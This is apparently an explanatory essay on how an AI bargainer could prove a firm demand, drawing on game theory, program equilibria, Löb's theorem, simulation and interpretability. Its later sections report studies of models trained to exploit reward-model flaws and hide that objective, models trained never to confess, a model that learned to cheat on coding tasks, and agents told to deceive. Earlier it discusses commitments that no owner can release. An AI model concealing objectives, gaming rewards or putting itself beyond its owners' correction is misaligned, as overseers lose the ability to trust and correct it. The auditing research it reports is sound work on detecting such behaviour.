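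In Miller and colleagues' version of the $100 split, getting less than $80 is a disaster for the agent. An agent that walks away with nothing also gets less than $80, so the description, taken literally, makes no deal as disastrous as accepting $50. An agent that still cared slightly about money would then take the $50. To rule this out, the preference has to make accepting a low offer worse than having no deal.

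Preferences are useful evidence even where they can't settle the question. An AI that still has its old preferences has a strong reason to look for a way around its constraint, while one with new preferences has a reason to keep the constraint working. This difference matters most for offers that nobody foresaw when designing the constraint. Readable source code is the natural way to prove a policy, and secure hardware is the natural way to prove a constraint.

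### A 10% chance of $80

Suppose the prover's new preferences assign a value of 1 to getting $80 or more and 0 to everything else, including no deal. This looks like a firm demand. The opponent then proposes a lottery that gives the prover a 10% chance of $80 and a 90% chance of nothing.

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, an agent values a gamble at the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For the prover, the lottery is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 and no deal is worth 0, so it accepts. The opponent keeps $20 if the prover wins and $100 if it loses, for an average of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 100 = $92. By its old preferences, the prover has traded a reliable $50 for an average of $8. Offering a 1% chance instead would raise the opponent's average to $99.20.

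To be firm, the prover has to prefer no deal to lotteries like these. Suppose $80 is still worth 1 to the prover and losing the lottery is still worth 0, but no deal is worth v. A lottery that the prover wins with probability q is worth q to it, so it refuses whenever q is less than v. An opponent that knows v will offer a winning probability only just above v.

| Value of no deal (v), and so the lowest chance accepted | Opponent's average | Prover's average |
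|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $92 | $8 |
| 0.5 | $60 | $40 |
| 0.625 | $50 | $50 |
| 0.9 | $28 | $72 |
| 0.99 | $20.80 | $79.20 |

If the opponent can offer lotteries, the change is worthwhile for the prover only if v is above 0.625. The prover can't raise v to 1 to refuse every lottery, because ending with no deal would then be as good to it as getting $80, and it would have no reason to accept $80.

No deal and a lost lottery both leave the prover with nothing, but to have these preferences it must prefer one to the other. It therefore has to care about how it came to have nothing. An inspector who checked only how the prover ranks amounts of money would miss this.

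Another design avoids the sharp step at $80. The prover still values each dollar equally, but it now values a failure to reach a deal at $80. It then refuses any certain sum under $80 and any lottery that pays less than $80 on average. It would accept a slightly better than 80% chance of winning the whole $100, but this costs the opponent slightly more than $80 on average, so the opponent gains nothing by proposing it. But the prover is indifferent between receiving $80 and reaching no deal, so the opponent would have to offer slightly more than $80 to be sure of a deal, and the prover would have little reason to help the talks succeed.

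With either design, the proof has to show how strongly the prover prefers one outcome to another, or show directly which lotteries it would refuse. It isn't enough for the opponent to learn that the prover ranks $80 above no deal and no deal above $50, because that ranking is the same for v = 0.1 and v = 0.99.

### Turning an indivisible stake back into a divisible one

Theorists of war have long used lotteries to study the same problem, in which rivals fail to reach a deal that both would prefer. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives its own example of two sides splitting $100. If they go to war, each side pays $20 and has an even chance of winning all the money, so war is worth $30 to each on average. Any split that gives each side between $31 and $69 is therefore better for both than fighting. But if the stake can't be divided, there might be no such split.

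Fearon accepted that logic but doubted that it explained many wars, because the parties can pay each other, link the dispute to other issues, take turns, or draw lots. He noted that Mafia dons have apparently avoided internal wars by using lotteries to divide construction contracts among families. But such arrangements often fail in practice. In the dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War, alternating kings would have violated too many domestic conventions to be workable. Fearon therefore attributed the obstacle more to domestic politics and similar causes than to the nature of what is at stake.

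The prover is trying to make its first $80 indivisible, whereas Fearon's negotiators try to make disputed issues divisible. The opponent can respond with payments, linked deals or lotteries. Convention stopped kings from alternating on the throne, but no convention will stop the opponent from using these devices, so the prover's own preferences or constraints have to rule out each one.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) went further than Fearon and argued that indivisibility does not explain war even when the stake really can't be divided. Suppose that state A would win a disputed territory with probability p, and that fighting would destroy a fraction d of its value. Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to its rival. If they drew lots with the same odds, the draw would be worth p to A and 1 − p to the rival. Both would do better, because their chances of winning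 are the same and nothing is destroyed. Powell observed that this is true even of states that enjoy taking risks.

His argument implies that two AIs that have each modified themselves to demand $80 would toss a coin for it if both place no value on failure, since an even chance is better than none. Miller and colleagues conclude that both would get nothing, but that happens only if the AIs also resist lotteries. When v is 0.9 for both, for example, each insists on a 90% chance of the $80, and no lottery can offer that to both because only one can win. No lottery satisfies both if their values of v add up to more than 1. Powell's result doesn't cover this case because his states care only about who gets the territory and how much of its value survives, so they mind losing a draw no more than losing a war.

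Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, call a conflict costly if some other outcome would have been better for all the agents involved. A deadlock between two such stubborn AIs is costly by their old preferences, since each could have had $50, but not by their new ones, because no available outcome would be better for both. The firmness that protects a prover from the 10% offer also prevents it from getting out of a deadlock with another agent like itself.

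### Holding both sides to the lottery

Powell argues that the real obstacle to awarding an indivisible stake by lot is that the loser may not honour the result. He compares it with binding arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute would both prefer arbitration to an expensive lawsuit if their chances of winning were about the same, but arbitration is of little use if the loser can still go to court or ignore the ruling. States have no court above them to prevent this.

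Either side could cheat in the $100 split. The prover that places no value on failure prefers another draw to nothing. If it loses and the opponent still needs its consent to collect the money, it can withhold consent and ask for another draw. With enough repetitions it would almost certainly win. If it wins the first draw, the opponent can exploit the same preference by refusing to pay the $80 and offering another 10% chance. So both sides have to give up control of the $100 before a draw that neither can predict or influence, and payment has to follow automatically, with no second draw.

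If nobody can hold both parties to the result of a lottery, the opponent cannot exploit a prover's willingness to accept one. But a prover would be unwise to rely on this, because any technology that can hold an AI to a firm demand could probably also hold two parties to a lottery's result. The better a prover can bind itself, the more it needs to show that its refusal extends to lotteries.

### A checklist for judging a proof

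The opponent concedes only if it is more than 60% confident that an offer of $50 would fail. It knows whether it is already bound, but it may doubt each of the other four claims. If it is 85% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 52%, so it offers $50. It would have to be about 88% sure of each before conceding. Very strong evidence for one claim can't make up for weak evidence elsewhere: certainty about the prover's preferences is of little use if there is an even chance that its owner will settle. A complete proof would establish all of the following:

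1. The system that the opponent has examined is the one that will answer its offers, and no other copy can answer instead.
2. That system will accept $80 and will refuse anything worth less, including side payments, linked deals and lotteries.
3. No owner, successor or other party can settle for less or release the system from its demand.
4. The refusal will last for as long as the opponent is able to wait.
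5. The opponent learns all of this while it is still free to raise its offer.

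## Proof by showing source code

An agent's source code is the program that decides what the agent does. If the code is short and clear, an opponent can work out how the agent would answer any offer, including offers that nobody has made. Code is therefore the most direct evidence that a prover will accept $80 and refuse anything worth less. Game theorists study such evidence through program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting.

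### Programs that compare text

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, where the two choices are called cooperating and defecting. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) describes a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player switches to a program that defects, the two programs no longer match, so the other program defects too and the switch gains nothing. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

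*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's general theorem that a program equilibrium can produce any outcome the players could reach by acting independently, as long as each gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the $100 split, that allows almost any division, as it did with hidden contracts on both sides. Readable code can make a commitment hold, but the theorem doesn't determine whose commitment will prevail.

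Comparing text is a fragile test. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that two such programs will defect against each other if one has an extra comment in its code, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. An opponent in the $100 split could still use text comparison by keeping a list of exact programs it had already examined and offering $80 to any prover that submitted one of them.

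A firm demand, such as refusing everything under $80, is also simpler than cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because the prover doesn't need to read the opponent's program. In the prisoner's dilemma, according to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), no commitment by one side alone will bring about mutual cooperation, so each player's commitment has to depend on the other's.

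### Programs that search for proofs

A more tolerant program looks for a proof of what the other program will do, regardless of how that program is written. Critch's example, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so no program can trick FairBot into cooperating and then defect against it.

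Two FairBots cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough. One might expect both searches to run out and both programs to defect, because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Critch and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try the puzzle without hints all got it wrong at first.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It states that if a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true," then it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will, so the system can prove from their code that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, a proof of P therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. The original theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, but Critch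 proved a version for limited searches.

The same reasoning seems to apply to a conditional demand, where the prover refuses $50 only from an opponent that has verified the demand. Suppose the prover's program refuses $50 exactly when a search as long as the opponent's would find a proof that it refuses $50. This apparently circular rule has the form that Löb's theorem requires, because a proof of the refusal would bring about the refusal. If the opponent searches far enough, it will find the proof and learn that the program would refuse $50. If it doesn't search, the program accepts $50, so the opponent still has an incentive not to search.

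Proof-searching programs can behave in ways their designers would not expect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares two designs. DUPOC, another version of FairBot, defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Although CUPOD is more lenient, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports that two CUPODs defect against each other when their searches are long enough, while two DUPOCs cooperate. Löb's theorem is again the reason, because a proof that both CUPODs defect would make them defect, and by the theorem that is enough for such a proof to exist. When DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, an outcome Critch and colleagues had left as an open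 problem.

The limit on proof length also matters. If CUPOD can consider only proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof that the program defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

An opponent in the $100 split must also choose a default offer. It could offer $50 unless it finds a proof that the prover would refuse, or $80 unless it finds a proof that the prover would accept $50. If it thinks most agents are ordinary, it will offer $50 by default, and the prover will then have to prove that it would refuse $50.

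### Running the other program

An opponent can also run a copy of the prover's program to see what it does. If two programs do this to each other, the simulations may never end, because each copy runs a copy of the other program. Cooper and colleagues describe a solution by Caspar Oesterheld. His program cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. If two such programs meet and ε is 5%, an average of 19 simulations start before one program cooperates without simulating, and all the programs before it in the chain then copy that choice. This method works even for a large neural network, where proving anything about the output may be impossible.

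Simulation also lets an opponent search for offers that get around an AI's firm demand. Before making a real offer, the opponent could test several on a copy of the AI, such as $50, then $50 and a favour, then a 10% chance of $80. It could then make whichever accepted offer gives away the least. This works only if the copy receives the same inputs as the original and can't tell that it is in a simulation.

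*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when one player can pay to simulate the other. In its main example, Alice is considering letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the company is honest, the two share a profit of $50,000, but it could instead take the whole $150,000. Alice expects to be cheated, so she declines. If she can first pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, there is one equilibrium in which the company cheats 7% of the time and Alice simulates five times in six. On average she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Some cheating remains because Alice would stop paying for simulations if the company never cheated.

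Simulation can also make threats effective. Kovařík and colleagues show that if someone pays a player more than it costs to simulate, the player always simulates. The simulated player then in effect moves first, because the simulator sees its choice and responds. In one of their example games, the player who can simulate would prefer not to be able to.

The $100 split follows the same pattern, because an opponent that always simulates gives the prover a reason to be firm. (Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always makes its best reply to what it finds, which rules out counter-threats.)

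Even a small simulation cost can remove the prover's gain. Suppose simulating the program costs the opponent $5. In one equilibrium, the prover submits a firm program one time in four, while the opponent simulates five times in eight and otherwise offers $50 without simulating. The prover averages $50, the same as an ordinary agent, and the opponent averages $37.50. There are other equilibria, including one where the prover is never firm and the opponent never simulates. But if the prover paid the opponent $6 to run the simulation, the opponent would always simulate. The prover could then submit a firm program every time and keep $74. A prover therefore has reason to make its program cheap to check.

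### Three programs that ask for $80

How much a reader can prove about a firm demand depends on how the program is written. Here are three versions:

```
def FixedFloor(offer, messages):
    return "accept" if offer >= 80 else "refuse"

def FlagFloor(offer, messages):
    if RELEASE_CODE in messages:
        return "accept"
    return "accept" if offer >= 80 else "refuse"

def OpaqueSearch(offer, messages):
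    return large_network_search(offer, messages)
```

It takes two lines to prove that FixedFloor accepts any number that is at least 80 and refuses any number below 80. Messages don't affect its decision. The code doesn't represent any preferences, so the proof covers only the prover's policy.

However, FixedFloor handles only numbers, so other code has to turn real proposals into numbers, and the reader must check that code as well. If it records a 10% chance of $80 as 80, FixedFloor will accept the lottery.

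A reader of FlagFloor's source code can prove that it refuses anything under $80 until the release code arrives, and that it accepts anything afterwards. But the reader can't tell from the source code who holds the release code or whether they will send it. If the opponent offers $50, a holder who prefers $50 to nothing has good reason to send it. The opponent needs 60% confidence to concede, so it will resist if it puts the chance of a release before the deadline above 40%. If FlagFloor has to answer before any message can arrive, it is as firm as FixedFloor.

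Anyone who tested the two programs without the release code would find no difference between them. Duclaux and colleagues note that, in general, a program that passes a set of tests can still behave differently on any input outside the set. Someone who reads FlagFloor's source code can see the release clause immediately.

OpaqueSearch uses a large neural network to decide. The reader can run it on an offer of $50 and see that it refuses. If the search involves no randomness and the inputs are the same, it will refuse again in the real talks. But this test doesn't establish whether it would refuse $51 or a lottery, and no short proof covers every offer.

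The prover can fix much of this by adding a line of readable code that refuses anything under $80 before the search begins. A reader could then prove the refusal without understanding the network, as long as the network can't rewrite that line. The opponent also needs to know that the prover will accept $80, so another line would have to accept every offer from $80 up, leaving the network no cash offers to decide. The network might still prefer $50 to nothing, which would give it a reason to look for a way around those lines. The opponent also needs evidence that the code it was shown is the code that will run, and that evidence would have to come from secure hardware.

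### Rice's theorem and the willing prover

Rice's theorem, a basic result in computer science, shows that no method can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has a given property, such as never accepting less than $80. The theorem applies to any property that concerns what programs do, rather than how they are written, and that some programs have and others don't.

No method can always tell from source code whether a bargaining program is firm, meaning that it will never accept less than $80. For any program Q, one can write a bargaining program that runs Q first and accepts $50 if Q ever finishes. This program is firm exactly when Q never finishes, so a method that could always identify firm programs could also always tell whether a program will finish. Alan Turing proved that no method can do that.

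Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but the opponent only has to judge one. It can offer $50 to any program it can't prove firm. A prover that wants $80 then has a reason to choose a program like FixedFloor. The theorem is more of a problem for an opponent trying to find out what an uncooperative agent will do.

Checking a simpler property that guarantees the one of interest can also help. Cooper and colleagues needed to know whether a program's output depended on its private random numbers, which is undecidable in general by Rice's theorem. They instead checked whether the program ever accessed those numbers. If a program passes this test, its output cannot depend on the numbers, although some harmless programs fail. Similarly, an opponent could require that a bargaining program never read its messages. This would rule out FlagFloor's release clause, along with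 some programs that read messages harmlessly.

For a more complicated program, the prover can attach a proof. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997, the supplier of a program includes a formal proof that the program obeys a stated rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and an opponent that receives the proof doesn't have to search for it. The search procedure that Critch and colleagues use for illustration tries every possible string of characters in alphabetical order. With 50 symbols, there are about 10^1699 strings of 1,000 characters, though real software searches more efficiently.

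The opponent doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof either. Duclaux and colleagues checked their own results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checked every proof. A person still has to check that the theorem expresses the intended claim. For example, a proof that a program refuses all cash offers under $80 doesn't show how it responds to lotteries.

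Some firm programs are much harder to certify than others. Suppose a program refuses $50 by default and accepts it only if a long search finds a reason to. Proving that it will refuse means proving that the search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues show that this proof can be longer than any proof the search would consider. An explicit rule against accepting $50 avoids the problem.

### When each rule depends on the other

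*Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (Wärneryd, 2014) proves that if players have at least two actions to choose from, no game can let each player see the other's complete strategy and respond to it however they like.

No collection of strategies can be complete if each strategy must specify an action against every strategy in the collection. Given any such collection, we can define a new strategy that, against each strategy s, does something different from what s does against a copy of itself. The new strategy differs from every s in its action against s, so it can't be in the collection. Adding it doesn't help, because the same construction then produces another one.

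One solution, used in program games, is to allow only strategies that a computer program can carry out. Wärneryd prefers to limit what the players can see, so that each learns only which of a few classes the other's strategy belongs to. Two classes can be enough for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, provided that they show how the other player would treat a cooperator.

The obstacle hardly affects an ordinary firm demand. FixedFloor ignores the opponent's program, so only the opponent responds to what it reads. To choose between offering $50 and $80, the opponent only needs to know whether the prover would accept $50.

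### Language models as writers and readers of code

Publishing a neural network's source code and all of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, could still leave readers with no idea what it prefers. The code mostly describes how to combine the weights, and what the network would refuse depends on the weights themselves. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "representational bottleneck" because an agent can't make sense of another agent's weights, and different sets of weights can represent the same behaviour. An opponent could use the published weights to simulate the network, but would need interpretability methods to work out its preferences.

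Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by having agents express their policies as ordinary source code. A large language model reads the other agent's code and repeatedly revises its own agent's code in response. They report good results in several coordination games and in a task where agents forage together, though the agents in all of these mostly share an interest in understanding each other. A prover could do the same by having its network write a program like FixedFloor and giving that program sole authority over the $100. The opponent could then read the program, but it would still need to know whether the network could take that authority back.

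*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measured how well language models read such code. The researchers gave models 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time with comments removed and class names disguised, and 84.2% of the time with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string. So it was mostly following the programs' logic rather than relying on hints from names. Models did worse on strategies that involve randomness.

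In the $100 split, 88% accuracy may not be enough to make the opponent concede. Suppose the opponent thinks there is a 10% chance that the prover is firm, and its reader is right 88% of the time about both firm and ordinary agents. A verdict of "firm" then raises the opponent's confidence to only about 45%, so it still offers $50. If the opponent had started at 20%, the same verdict would raise its confidence to about 65%, and it would concede. Newer models may well read code more accurately, but a prover trying to mislead the reader would probably write harder programs than the ones in this test.

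Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each agent could see its opponent's previous program before writing its own next one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive whenever it helped, including in how they presented their code. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not substantially outperform their opponents. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, neither of which involves bargaining over a fixed sum. The agents also had ten chances to adapt to one another, whereas a prover that bluffs in a single encounter needs to succeed only once.

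### Showing only part of the code

A prover may have reasons to keep some of its code private. An opponent that learned exactly how much it values no deal could offer it a lottery barely good enough to accept. The evaluator that Miller and colleagues imagine would hide most of the program, but it would reveal this value because it reports the utility function. An evaluator that reported only whether the prover refuses every certain sum under $80 would keep the value private, although the opponent might still guess that a lottery was worth trying.

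Silence can also reveal information. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If everyone knows that the AGI can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so attackers will take silence to mean the castle is weak. Similarly, if firm provers can easily get a certificate from an evaluator, an opponent will assume that a prover without one is ordinary. Miller and colleagues expect many AGIs would come to favour utility functions that others can easily verify from their code.

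In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton study agents that reveal private information only if the other side's commitments meet certain conditions. For example, a prover might reveal how it values lotteries only to an opponent whose program never offers them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* objects that this mechanism requires agents to reveal their models' source code. That may be impractical, and parties' commitments may not work together if they are implemented differently.

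Duclaux and colleagues propose a measure of partial disclosure. In their model, a program receives a list of the programs it might be facing, with a probability for each, instead of seeing the other program itself. They define transparency as the share, from 0 to 1, of the uncertainty about the other program's identity that this information removes. Each program also has a level of caution, which is how much probability it must put on opponents it would cooperate with before it cooperates.

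Partial transparency provably makes no difference to the outcomes of pure equilibria, those in which no player randomises, if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the player likes. The outcomes are then the same as if the programs had no access to each other's code. A disclosure therefore doesn't help the prover if the rival can't use it to distinguish FixedFloor from a lookalike that accepts $50.

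Duclaux and colleagues then ran simulations of the prisoner's dilemma with eight programs, in which the more successful programs became more common over time. They used behavioural signals, which make programs harder to tell apart the more similarly they act, and syntactic signals, which make programs harder to tell apart the more similar their code is.

| Caution | Transparency at which full cooperation first appears |
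|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 (behavioural signals), 0.07 (syntactic signals) |
| 0.8 | 0.48 (behavioural signals) |
| 1 | 1 (both kinds of signal) |

The change from defection to cooperation is abrupt. With caution at 0.8 and behavioural signals, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection, while at 0.48 every simulated population ends up cooperating fully. These figures depend on an assumption about how long the proof that a search has failed must be, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

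These numbers don't carry over to the $100 split. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can gain from reading each other, whereas an opponent that verifies a firm demand gives up $30. Which fact the opponent learns may also matter more than how much it learns. Suppose the prover is equally likely to be running any of eight programs, four of which would accept $50. An opponent that learns only whether the program is one of those four has removed just a third of its uncertainty, measured in bits, but it knows whether an offer of $50 would fail.

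## Proof by looking inside a trained model

Suppose a program like OpaqueSearch decides whether the prover accepts an offer, and the prover hands its neural network over for inspection. The opponent can then examine the network's weights, activations and training record, and test its behavior. The weights determine how the network responds to every input. The activations are the temporary values the network computes while handling one input, such as an offer of $50. The training record consists of the examples, instructions and scores that shaped the weights.

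Researchers use interpretability methods to try to infer what a network's weights make it prefer. In the experiments closest to such a proof, they either measure what language models prefer or search the models for objectives that other researchers planted.

### Asking the network to choose

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The models could answer only A or B. The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders to estimate the probability of each choice.

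They then looked for a utility function that would predict the choices. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies from one answer to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). If the variation follows a bell curve, the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Such a function predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models.

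In the $100 split, let x be no deal and y be $50. If the gap between the averages is twice the square root in the formula, the network chooses no deal 97.7% of the time. But if the opponent could repeat its $50 offer 30 times, and each answer were independent, the opponent would have an even chance of at least one acceptance. So the exact probability of refusal matters, as well as which option the network usually prefers.

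The opponent could also use this method to estimate v, the value the prover places on no deal. Mazeika and colleagues measured how models value delayed money by asking them to choose between $1,000 now and various sums later, then estimating the sum at which they were indifferent. An opponent could instead ask the prover to choose between no deal and various chances of $80. The prover's answers may not be consistent enough for this. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce models' judgments of how much a person would pay for things. Those judgments concerned other people's preferences rather than the models' own, but an estimate of v needs the same kind of numerical consistency.

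A model's activations offer a partial check on its answers. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that predict a model's preferences from its activations. In the larger models, the probes predicted preferences almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the models' choices. This suggests that the models represent how much they value an outcome, instead of producing each answer from scratch, but it doesn't show that they use that representation when they act.

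### Preferences that change with the wording

Critics doubt that such preferences are stable. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that most evaluations phrase each question only one way, and found that using several phrasings exposed inconsistencies in models' moral preferences. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Rozen and colleagues in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how the researchers elicited them.

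Mazeika and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over different framings. That is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know a model's typical preference, but an opponent can choose whichever wording suits it best, so the prover has to refuse even under the wording most likely to make it give in. An opponent with the weights can search for that wording on its own copy for as long as it likes.

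Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested something close to this. They took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three less attractive and three more attractive versions of each. Models then chose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving a statement should never make the model less likely to choose it. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the resulting series of choice rates rose or stayed level from the worst version to the best. The highest score was 80.1%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on.

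When the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. The inconsistency appeared only when they compared the versions with something else. A bargainer makes that kind of comparison when it weighs an offer against no deal, so a network with this fault might refuse $60 and $70 but accept $65.

The test is strict, since one small dip in a series of seven counts as a failure. Most of the series came close to a steady rise. Amounts of money may also be easier to keep in order than statements about religion or personal freedom. But consistency on one subject did not reliably predict consistency on another. With reasoning turned on, models averaged 89% on statements about life and species and 39% on personal freedom. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 went from 25.3% to 58.2% when allowed to reason. A rival should therefore test a model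 on bargaining, with the same settings the model will use in the talks.

Even a stable preference may have little effect on what a model does. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they valued most only a little over 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the preferences of seven models well enough to predict 94% of their further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as competitions, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Blind judges preferred the work written for a highly valued outcome in 51.2% of comparisons, no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect, although urging the models to do well improved the work in 25 of them.

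This result is less of a problem for predicting how a network would answer a $50 offer, because accepting or refusing is itself a choice between options. But a network that sincerely chooses no deal over $50 every time might still fail to defend its demand in other ways, such as by examining a complicated deal closely enough to notice that it is worth only $60.

### Searching for planted objectives

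Auditing experiments test whether investigators can discover a model's objective when the model won't admit to it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, and to conceal that objective. For example, the model believed that graders favoured recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

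The model is difficult to catch by questioning alone. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it from a publicly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on invented documents describing about 50 flaws, then on answers that exploited those flaws, and finally on conversations that taught it not to confess. It then almost never confessed, even when questioned by an AI that knew the secret. Two indirect methods also failed, though they had revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model.

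Looking inside the rebuilt model was more promising. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler recurring patterns called features. One feature was active both when the model exploited several different flaws and when it read the documents describing them. But it also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers weren't sure that it would have led an auditor to the objective.

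In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) applied another method, the Jacobian lens, to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained. The lens finds words that a model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them. If h is the model's activations at some layer and h_final is the activations from which it picks its next word, the lens uses the derivative ∂h_final/∂h, averaged over many positions in a thousand texts. This average shows which words a pattern of activations generally makes more likely, now or later. The lens applies it to the activations at a particular moment to produce a ranked list of words.

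Just before the model answered, "reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared near the top of its list, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. If a firm demand left a similar trace in an AI, an opponent might find words about refusal when the AI read a $50 offer. But the researchers already knew which words to look for. An opponent who didn't would have to pick them out from ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

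A trace of a preference also doesn't guarantee that the preference controls the outcome. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues identified which of two options Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, then wrote the start of its answer so that it chose the other one. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, as though the model were objecting, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had not wanted. An opponent can't normally write the start of the prover's reply, but if something else in the talks pushed the network into accepting $50, an internal objection might not stop it.

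AuditBench is the broadest test of such methods. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model with various tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could only talk to the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another AI write many passages for the model to continue.

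Tools that examine activations helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, and slightly lowered it on models trained more thoroughly not to confess. The tools often revealed relevant evidence that the investigator ignored or misread, so a more capable investigator would probably do better. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

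### Ruling out an exception

The auditors in these studies were looking for something that was present in the model. An opponent does the same when it finds a preference for no deal over accepting $50. But it also needs to know that the network has no exceptions to this preference, including for offers that nobody has tested.

Testing can show that exceptions are rare. If a network refuses 3,000 randomly chosen offers in a row, the opponent can be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than one in a thousand offers of that kind. But this is little evidence about other kinds of offer or unusual circumstances. AuditBench includes models that give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this behaviour by ordinary questioning, and none of the tools that examined activations helped. Having the models generate users' messages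 did work, because they produced users who claimed to be from Anthropic.

Activations have the same limitation, because a network computes them only for the input it is given. Gurnee and colleagues also studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens when the model began ordinary coding work, but not when the request had nothing to do with code. The researchers also warn that a model might carry out a well-practised behaviour without using the representations that the lens detects.

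The training record cannot replace testing, because models generalise beyond their examples. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues left five of the graders' flaws out of the examples of exploitation, and the model learned to exploit those flaws too. An honest record could therefore show that a prover had trained its network to refuse low offers, but not everything the network had learned to accept. Theoretical work also shows that some hidden behaviours can be infeasible to detect.

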